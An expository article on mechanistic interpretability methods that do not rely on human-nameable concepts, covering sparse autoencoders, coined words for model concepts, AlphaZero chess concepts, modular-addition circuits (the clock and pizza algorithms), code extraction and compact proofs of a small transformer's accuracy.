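# Mechanistic Analysis of Neural Networks Without Human-Nameable Concepts

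## Explaining a neural network without naming its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying the numbers inside it as well as its behaviour. Most researchers in the field break a network into parts and label each part with a word or phrase, such as "the colour red" or "flattery". A smaller group works without labels. They prove bounds on a network's accuracy, estimate its behaviour from its weights, split those weights into separate pieces, measure the geometry of training, or test whether a network searches through options before it acts. Some of them think the right words do not exist yet, and others think words are the wrong thing to look for.

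### A network with six weights

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Take a very small one, which receives two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and should return the gap between them. It has two internal units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)  
h₂ = max(0, y − x)  
output = h₁ + h₂

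The network has six weights: 1 and −1 into the first neuron, −1 and 1 into the second, and a 1 from each neuron to the output. These are its parameters, and they stay the same for every input. The values h₁ and h₂ are activations, which depend on the input. For x = 0.9 and y = 0.2, h₁ is 0.7, h₂ is 0 and the output is 0.7. The two neurons form a layer. A large language model has dozens of layers and billions of parameters. Most such models are transformers, which also have attention heads that carry information from one position in a text to another.

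Training sets the weights. It starts from random values, measures the error on example inputs, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The error measure is called the loss. Here the loss could be the squared difference between the output and the true gap, and it is zero with the weights above. Developers choose the training procedure, but the result is a list of numbers with no explanation.

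A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that carries one piece of information, and it need not correspond to a single neuron. In the small network, h₁ − h₂ equals x − y, the signed difference, which neither neuron carries alone. Ablation means removing or weakening part of a network to see what depends on it. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the output for (0.9, 0.2) from 0.7 to 0 but leaves the output for (0.2, 0.9) at 0.7, because the first neuron affects the output only when x is larger than y. A mechanism is a part of the computation that is used for some inputs but not others. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation, such as the first neuron with its two incoming weights and its outgoing weight.

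### Labelled features and where they fail

A person can read six weights, but for larger networks the usual procedure is to decompose the network into components, describe what each one does, and test the description (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Single neurons are the obvious components, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that people see as unrelated. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network holds more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cautions that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

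The standard tool for separating shared features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. Its encoder turns one layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given input. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few that remain. If training succeeds, each latent represents one feature. A person or another language model then labels each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

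That last step can produce a label that fits the top examples and little else. This can happen even in the six-weight network. Its first neuron activates most strongly for pairs like (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.01), so someone who looked only at the top ten would label it "x near one, y near zero". But the neuron also has an activation of 0.2 for (0.5, 0.3), which doesn't fit the label. Something similar happens in autoencoders. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that begin with "e", which stops responding to "elephant" once another latent covers that word. Anyone who relies on the label "begins with e" will wrongly expect the latent to respond to "elephant" and will have no warning of the mistake.

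Autoencoders also leave things out. In one test that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Other researchers could predict much of the reconstruction error from the original activations, which suggests that the error contains structure the method failed to catch. Even a perfect set of latents would describe the activations, not the weights that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. Parameter decomposition tries to fill that gap.

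Some features have no word that describes them. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and say explicitly that it need not have a natural human description. They add that researchers have hardly explored concepts without one. Labelling handles these features badly, because the labeller has to write something and the nearest familiar word will usually look plausible.

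### Three meanings of "without human-nameable concepts"

The phrase covers three situations that are easy to run together.

A structure may simply have no name yet. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, but they could then describe it well enough with existing mathematical vocabulary.

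An explanation may also do its job without any name. Suppose someone wants to verify that the output of the six-weight network never exceeds 1. Neither x − y nor y − x can be larger than 1, and when one is positive the other is negative, so at most one neuron is active at a time and the output is at most 1. This argument never uses the idea of a gap or a distance, though that idea may make the network easier for a person to think about.

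An explanation may also be too large for a person to read. If the shortest accurate account of a language model has billions of steps, a person might be able to name any particular step, but the whole account would be unreadable even if every step had a name. New vocabulary therefore doesn't solve this problem, though it does help when a structure merely lacks a name.

### Who reads the explanation

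How to explain a network depends a lot on who the explanation is for. Barez and colleagues describe current methods as largely human-centric, meaning that researchers want an understanding that people can interpret and reason about. This is more a habit than a requirement. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, and under this definition the knowledge does not have to be put into words.

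Researchers can also test an explanation with a proof checker, a program that accepts an argument only if every step follows. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how this works for compact proofs, which guarantee something about a network's performance and take much less computation to check than running every input. Researchers turn their explanation into a verifier program, which takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. An explanation that gets the mechanism right allows a tighter bound for less computation, so the quality of the bound tests the explanation, whether or not anybody finds it illuminating. The test is demanding, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

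An estimation algorithm deduces a best guess from the network's structure, without proving that the guess is correct. For example, if x and y are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, each neuron in the small network has an average activation of 1/6, so the average output is 1/3. Running a few thousand random pairs through the network would give about the same answer, but the deduction doesn't require any samples.

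*Competing with sampling*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives the clearest account of what this would mean for a large network. ARC expects the mathematical structure of neural networks to be generally far too complex for people to understand fully. It therefore imagines an explanation written in a formal language, which might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. No person would have to read it, because an algorithm would take it as input and estimate the quantity of interest, such as how often the network's output would trip a detector for catastrophic actions. ARC contrasts this goal of full, algorithmic understanding with the partial, human understanding that almost all other interpretability research pursues. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such an algorithm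 can do at least as well as random sampling given the same computing time.

ARC drops the requirement that a network's parts match human concepts, but its approach still uses human concepts elsewhere. Someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and build the detector, and how relevant an estimate is depends on the question it answers.

### The case for coining new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) accepts that machine concepts often lack names, but concludes that people should invent some. It starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. One of its examples is move 37 in the second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised strong players, and according to the paper, the general idea behind it is still not understood. A new word would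 let people refer to such an idea before they understood it. They could use the word in ordinary sentences, and it would offer a useful level of detail, coarser than a list of weights and finer than a benchmark score.

They also think new words guard against wishful interpretation. Researchers once found a neuron whose activation tracked a text's sentiment reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". If the researchers had called it "sentiment-M", with M for machine, people would be less quick to assume it matched the human concept of sentiment.

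Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a new word to a language model's vocabulary as a single token, use it in prompts, and train only its embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token) on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. All other weights stay frozen, so the model is unchanged when the word is absent. One of their words stood for variety. In a guessing game with the numbers 1 to 9, Google's Gemma model guessed 5 and 7 so often that even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of hitting the target. With the new word in the prompt, the guesses spread out and the chance rose sharply.

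Variety is a human concept, though, and it is harder to convey a machine's concept to people. To attempt this, the researchers trained a word, "good-M", on the answers that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. Answers to requests for "extremely good-M" responses averaged 3.8 out of 5 in Gemma's own scoring, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good-M" ones. The gap is small (Gemma scores most things a 4), and the experiment revealed little about Gemma's standard except that refusals often scored lowest.

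Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, also asked the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, in a small Gemma 3 model. They then replaced the words in the prompt with the model's own definitions to see whether the behaviour persisted. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's default behaviour and the training examples, and the long definitions closed 83%. The definitions were often good, but not reliably. A word that made the model overuse "like" closed the whole gap, but its definition closed only 32%.

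A label can pass a causal test, by changing a model's behaviour in the right direction, and still mislead a person who reads it as an explanation. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word that produced single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Few people would take "Give me a lack answer" as a request for brevity, but the phrase cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym.

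Hewitt and colleagues concede that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. Most of the words in both papers also stand for ideas that the researchers chose and could already express in a phrase, so there is little evidence that a new word can convey an unknown machine concept to people. Hewitt and colleagues answer calls for a complete map of a network's circuits by noting that biologists have mapped the entire wiring of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand the worm. That is a good reason not to give such a map to a person, but it has less force against ARC, whose explanations are meant for an algorithm to read.

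### Chess concepts taught by example

Better evidence that people can absorb a machine's concepts comes from chess, where the teaching used no new words. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although its training included no human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts AlphaZero had learned that human players did not already know.

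AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations before it moves, so each position yields a preferred line of play and some worse ones. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a vector v in the space of activations. They looked for a v with few non-zero entries that satisfied v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

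This gave them many candidates, which they put through two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

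The students were four grandmasters who all held or had held a world championship title. Each tried puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles. No one gave them labels for the concepts. In the table, a puzzle counts as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
| --- | --- | --- |
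| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. In one position from the study, most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on Black's weakened king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, a slow plan that is the only way to keep the advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies.

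They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. Four people is a small sample, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The players may also have learned only that the counterintuitive move tends to be correct. The experiment with earlier versions of AlphaZero controlled for this kind of general improvement by training some of them on random AlphaZero positions instead, but the grandmaster experiment had no such control. The grandmasters were also some of the best players alive, and the concepts they worked on had already passed a test of teachability. How much of AlphaZero's remaining knowledge a person could learn this way is unknown.

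## Algorithms for modular addition that were named after they were found

Small networks that learn modular addition provide the best-studied case of a mechanism that had no name when researchers found it. Modular addition is the clock-face arithmetic from the previous section, in which 10 + 5 makes 3 on a twelve-hour clock. In general, a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. The network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and produces p scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. Its answer is the number with the highest logit.

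### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113, which gives 12,769 possible questions. They used 30% for training and the rest for testing. The network soon answered every training question correctly, but its accuracy on the test questions stayed low, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers use the term "grokking" for this delayed jump from memorising to generalising.

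Grokking, a network's late improvement on unseen examples, is odd because the training loss was already close to zero when it happened. But training also included weight decay, which kept shrinking all the weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

### Adding by rotation

Nobody had told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues worked out its method from the weights and called it "Fourier multiplication".

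The network first turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The number a becomes the angle wa, which the network stores as the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), a point on a circle. It then combines the two points using the school formulas for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)  
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each candidate answer c:

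logit(c) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here exactly when c equals a + b mod p. Because the cosine is periodic, the sum wraps around mod p without a separate step.

Take 3 + 4 with p = 5 and k = 1, so that each unit is 72°. The number 3 sits at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 sits at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The two formulas give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which is the point at 144°. The logits are then:

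| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest is at 2, which is 7 mod 5.

With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which leaves little margin for error. The trained network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2, because numbers close together on one circle are usually far apart on another.

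### Testing the description

Nanda and colleagues checked this account with ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also found that the logits depended almost entirely on ten directions in the activations of the network's 512 neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

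When an ablation improves a network, that is strong evidence that the description includes everything the network needs. The description matched individual neurons less closely. A formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance for 433 neurons, and less for the other 79.

The researchers then measured how well the network would have done at each stage of training with only its five final frequencies. That score began to improve long before test accuracy did. The network memorised answers for about 1,400 passes, then gradually built the rotation circuit until about pass 9,400. Test accuracy jumped only in the final stage, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. But this measurement requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would grok.

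Later work has looked at where the frequencies come from. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, and the winner depends on each frequency's initial strength and how well its phases lined up. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that most earlier studies identify the circuit in a trained network without explaining why training should produce it. Training does not have to find sine waves just because they can represent modular addition.

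### A second method

The step that multiplies cosines and sines is awkward for a network's neurons, which only add inputs and cut off negative totals. Attention heads can help, since they multiply one quantity computed from the input by another. To see what happens without that help, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed to weight the two numbers equally. Both learned addition mod 59 and placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two models added differently. They called the known method the clock and the new one the pizza.

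The pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points. For 3 + 4 mod 5, the points are at 216° and 288°, so the midpoint is at 252°, inside the circle and 0.81 from its centre. The other pairs that sum to 2 are 1 + 1, whose midpoint is on the rim at 72°, and 0 + 2, whose midpoint is also at 72° but only 0.31 from the centre. Since 72° and 252° are opposite directions, all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the region closest to that line is a pair of opposite pizza slices.

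To read off the answer, the network doubles the angle. Twice 72° is 144°, and twice 252° is 504°, which is also 144° after a full turn. That is the angle for 2. The doubling needs no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. (The six-weight network in the previous section computes |x − y| in just this way.) The resulting logit is

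|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the distance is close to zero and the network can hardly tell the answers apart. Several circles make up for this. With one circle, the fixed-attention network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention got everything right with three.

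Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the methods apart. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two numbers' embeddings. The responses are alike in the pizza method but generally not in the clock method. Distance irrelevance is low when the correct answer's score depends heavily on a − b, as the extra factor in the pizza formula implies it does for that method.

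| Measurement | Fixed attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

As the strength of attention varied gradually, networks switched fairly sharply from one profile to the other. Wider networks switched at a higher attention strength.

However, the two names applied to only a minority of the networks. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34% had embeddings that arranged the numbers in clean circles. The share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. The rest had embeddings shaped like lines, three-dimensional curves or something messier, and Zhong and colleagues left them for future study.

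### One method or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of one more abstract method, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. If two nearly identical networks instead learned unrelated algorithms for the same task, an explanation of one would be unlikely to apply to the other.

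The exact theorem lets someone recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it belongs to the set {2, 5, 8, 11, 14}. If it also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5, it belongs to {3, 8, 13}. Only 8 is in both. Sets like these are called cosets. A prime modulus has no smaller factors, so it has no useful cosets, but a wave can approximate one. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, a cosine has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on. With modulus 67, which is prime, the same frequency gives 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12, and the value keeps falling from there. McCracken and colleagues call a group of numbers with similar cosine values an approximate coset. Each frequency gives an approximate coset of candidate answers, and the cosets from several frequencies overlap most at the right answer.

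The researchers first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has factors, and at first the networks did seem to learn frequencies that divided the modulus more often. But the networks usually learned only one such frequency alongside others that didn't divide the modulus, and the neurons for both kinds behaved the same way. So the researchers loosened the theorem to cover both.

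The idea of an approximate coset may now be too loose. McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron with a sine-wave input is active on one, so finding an approximate coset adds little to finding the sine wave. Their prediction about the number of frequencies is more informative. They prove that randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones if their number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in trained networks did follow a logarithmic curve. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this.

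In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and analyzed the inputs to each group together. In both the clock and pizza networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the inputs formed the same disc. Adding the points for a and b as vectors produces this disc, which had been supposed to distinguish the pizza algorithm. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together. A network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus instead. The researchers conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

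Zhong and colleagues took their measurements from gradients and final logits, so the two networks could still differ in what happens after the first layer. The disc also does not undermine the ablations of Nanda and colleagues, which concern the neurons' output and the logits. According to all these studies, the numbers enter as points on circles and the answer comes out as a sum of cosines. The names "clock" and "pizza" describe what happens in between, which is still in dispute.

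### Addition in language models

The total in ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, but each of its digits does, so the last digit of 47 + 85 is 7 + 5 mod 10. A language model could therefore use circles for the digits if it also kept track of the size of the answer. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews evidence from earlier work that language models represent numbers with waves, using slow ones to approximate the size of an answer and fast ones for the modular part.

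Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the resulting shape as a helix, which circles while advancing in one direction. In the model they studied most closely, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 use that helix to produce the answer. The helix for a + b had a causal effect on the answer and, with only nine parameters, fitted the model's activations at some layers better than a general-purpose method with 27 dimensions.

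This is good evidence that three language models compute a helix for the sum, but it doesn't settle how they do it. Kantamneni and Tegmark take it as compelling evidence that the models use the clock algorithm, but the pizza algorithm also ends with a point at the angle of a + b. Even a network long regarded as a textbook example of the clock algorithm turned out to contain the pizza algorithm's disc.

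Later work suggests that the circles arise partly from how text is split into chunks, called tokens. Many language models treat up to three digits as one token. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models that learn addition from scratch develop circular representations when a sum spans several tokens, because each output token is then a sum modulo 1000. When the whole sum fits in one token, several strategies work, and which one the model learns varies with the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. Language models also don't always use a circle where one would seem natural. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama, a family of models from Meta, uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

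### Extracting code without names

Finding these methods took a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate it with MIPS, a system that converts a trained network into Python code. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a few activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

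MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can learn the task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. If the hidden states fall into tight clusters or onto a regular grid, MIPS replaces them with bits or whole numbers. The network's behaviour then reduces to lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce them. This process doesn't require a person or a language model to say what any part is for.

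On a benchmark of 62 small tasks, MIPS produced perfectly accurate code for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given examples of inputs and outputs instead of a network, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark included only tasks that the recurrent networks had learned perfectly, so MIPS's failures came from the extraction. Some networks were too noisy to convert into exact whole numbers, and others stored information in continuous values. MIPS extracted a running sum modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8.

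In the network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which two bits can represent. The code that MIPS generated uses one bit for the output and the other to record whether to carry a 1. After MIPS generated the code, Michaud and colleagues recognised it as a ripple-carry adder, a standard circuit that adds column by column, as people do on paper.

Extracted code can also be correct but unreadable. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, MIPS with its simplification steps produced a program that stores the five numbers and adds them. Without those steps, it produced a program that starts from values such as 198, −11 and 483 and updates them using five equations. Both programs give the right sums, and a computer could run or check either, but only the first looks like an explanation to a person.

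### A network with a designer

A name mattered much more in a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which released a network with all its weights and asked people to work out what the network did. The network took in text and returned 0 for almost every input. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* follows one solver, a student called Alex.

He saw at once that nobody had trained this network, because its weights were all whole numbers. The last two layers compared 16 bytes with a fixed target and returned 1 only if every byte matched. He had complete access to the weights and tried to work backwards from the target by purely mechanical analysis. He cut the problem from about two million nodes to 75,000 by merging redundant neurons, but an equation solver still could not finish. A different kind of solver reduced it to 20,000 yes-or-no variables but also failed to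 solve it.

Then he asked himself what a puzzle designer would have built. It had to be a function that is easy to run forwards and very hard to reverse, and a hash function, which scrambles text into a fixed-length code, fits that description. The layer widths also suggested a hash, because they repeated in 32 identical blocks. He ran text through the network and several common hash functions, and found that the network's output matched MD5's.

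Once he had the name MD5, he could match the network's neurons to the published algorithm's variables. He found that the network went wrong on inputs longer than 32 characters, a bug Jane Street had not known about. Knowing the intended algorithm let him find exactly where the network departed from it, but anyone relying on the name alone would have predicted the wrong output for long inputs. He eventually found the answer by testing pairs of English words until one produced the target hash.

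None of this is easy to apply to a trained network. Alex could guess the function because a person had chosen it to make a good puzzle. No one chooses the algorithm that a network learns, so there are no such intentions to infer, and the algorithm may not match any published one.

### What the names added

Researchers named the algorithms for modular addition after writing down their formulas, whereas MD5 had a name and a specification long before Jane Street built its network. Later work has relied more on the formulas than on the names. One method has had three names, including the "trigonometric" algorithm in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), and its predictions are the same under all three.

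Knowing the formulas can help researchers find structure that behavioural tests miss. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) included networks trained on data with so many wrong answers that they never generalised. Their accuracy was only 0.40%, but their weights contained waves whose phases roughly followed the rule for addition. When the researchers built idealised networks using those phases, accuracy rose to 95.8%. That score partly reflects the clean waves the researchers supplied, but they could build the idealised networks only because they knew which formula to look for.

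Researchers at first missed the addition algorithm in networks trained on modular multiplication because they looked for it in its original form. Networks that learned addition used a handful of frequencies, while those that learned multiplication seemed to use nearly all of them, and researchers took this as a sign of a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the apparent difference to computing the frequencies with the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so this equals 3³, which is 6 mod 7, and 4 × 5 = 20 does leave remainder 6. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the multiplication networks also use only a few frequencies, and their method is the one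 already known from addition.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies the readout test of Nanda and colleagues to an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures, and finds the same trigonometric terms.

Proving an algorithm correct depends even less on having a name for it. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a program verifier, to show that their extracted adder is correct for all binary numbers, not just the ones they had tested. They had to specify what the code does and what counts as a correct sum, but they did not have to identify the code as a ripple-carry adder.

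## Proving how accurate a small transformer is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved guarantees about trained networks directly, without first extracting code from them. They wanted to know whether understanding how a network works could let them prove such guarantees with less computation than running the network on every input. Formal verification takes a lot of work even for ordinary software, so they picked the very simple task of finding the largest number in a short list. ARC funded the work.

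### What counts as a proof

The statement to be proved has the form

average score on a specified distribution of inputs ≥ b

where the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that the average is the network's accuracy. A verifier program reads the weights and computes b. A separate mathematical argument shows that, whatever the weights of a network with this design, the program never returns a number above the true accuracy. The explanation of the network determines which shortcuts the program takes. A wrong explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, only a low one.

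Gross and colleagues judge a proof by how much computation it takes to check and by how tight its bound is. The computation is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs, since the written argument is short by comparison. Tightness is b divided by the true accuracy. Doing well on only one of these is easy. A program that immediately returns zero takes as little computation as possible but proves nothing. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation.

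In any proof between these extremes, the verifier gives the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out whatever values would hurt accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. It makes the test stricter than most, since an ordinary ablation might set those parts to zero or to their average. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real pathway in a network and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. In a compact proof, missing a pathway that matters lowers the proven bound on accuracy.

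### A transformer that finds the largest number

The main experiments used lists of K = 4 whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The transformer has one layer with one attention head, no ordinary neurons and 8,320 weights. It reads a list and produces 64 logits. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists, and the copies averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible lists.

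An attention head does two jobs, each with its own set of weights. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines how much the last position attends to each number in the list. It gives every number a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines how the head changes the logits when it attends to a given number. The last number in the list also affects the logits through a direct path that bypasses the head.

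In these networks, the attention score rises by about 1.24 each time a number increases by 1. The softmax is exponential, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the list (10, 50, 49, 30), the head puts about 77% of its attention on 50, 23% on 49 and almost none on the others. The OV circuit then copies the number the head attends to, raising its logit above the rest by about 22 on average. With those average figures, the logit for 50 is about 12 higher than the logit for 49.

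The rest of the network matters little. Removing the effect of position on attention changed accuracy by no more than 0.01 percentage points, and the direct path makes only small contributions. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists.

### From 141 trillion operations to two million

The brute-force proof runs all 16.8 million lists and takes about 141 trillion operations. It uses no knowledge of the network at all.

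A proof that needs much less computation relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the list (10, 30, 50, 20), the largest number is 50, and the last number, 20, needs separate treatment because it sets the attention scores and feeds the direct path. That leaves 10 and 30 as filler. If the network answers correctly when both fillers are 10 and when both are 30, it also answers correctly with one of each, because a mixture can't do more harm than the worse of the two. The verifier therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one filler), assuming the worst about their order. There are at most about a million such cases, and precomputing the products of the weight matrices makes each one quick to check. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of possible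 inputs per position (here 64³). It takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

To use less than cubic compute, the verifier can't check every combination of largest, last and filler number. Because smaller numbers get less attention, it can instead treat all fillers far enough below the largest as one group. Typical values from the network show why the gap between the largest number and the fillers matters. When the head attends only to the largest number, the right answer leads every other answer by at least about 7. When it attends only to a smaller number, some wrong answer can gain about 43. If the list contains 50 and 49, the head attends to 49 about 3.4 times less than to 50, which cuts the wrong answer's possible gain to 12.5. That is still more than 7, so the verifier has to count the list as a failure.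 If the list contains 48 instead of 49, the gain falls to 3.6 and the list can pass.

The real network usually gets both lists right. The wrong answer that benefits most from attention to 49 may differ from the one that comes closest to outscoring the right answer when the head attends to 50, but tracking this would require checking the combinations that the proof is designed to avoid.

Taking worst cases separately can also discard information unnecessarily. Suppose one part of the network adds 5 to the right answer's lead when the last number is even, and another part subtracts 5 when it is even. The two always cancel, but the first part's worst case is 0 (an odd number) and the second's is −5 (an even number). Adding these gives −5, which no list could produce. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one term into the other before taking the worst cases. This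 raised the guaranteed accuracy of their basic sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation.

The most detailed proofs also simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. One pattern accounts for nearly all of the table. Every row is about the same, and the scores rise steadily from small numbers to large ones. The strength of this pattern, measured by its singular value, is about 7,800, compared with about 13 for the next strongest. A verifier can compute the main pattern exactly and bound the rest.

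| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 4.2 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
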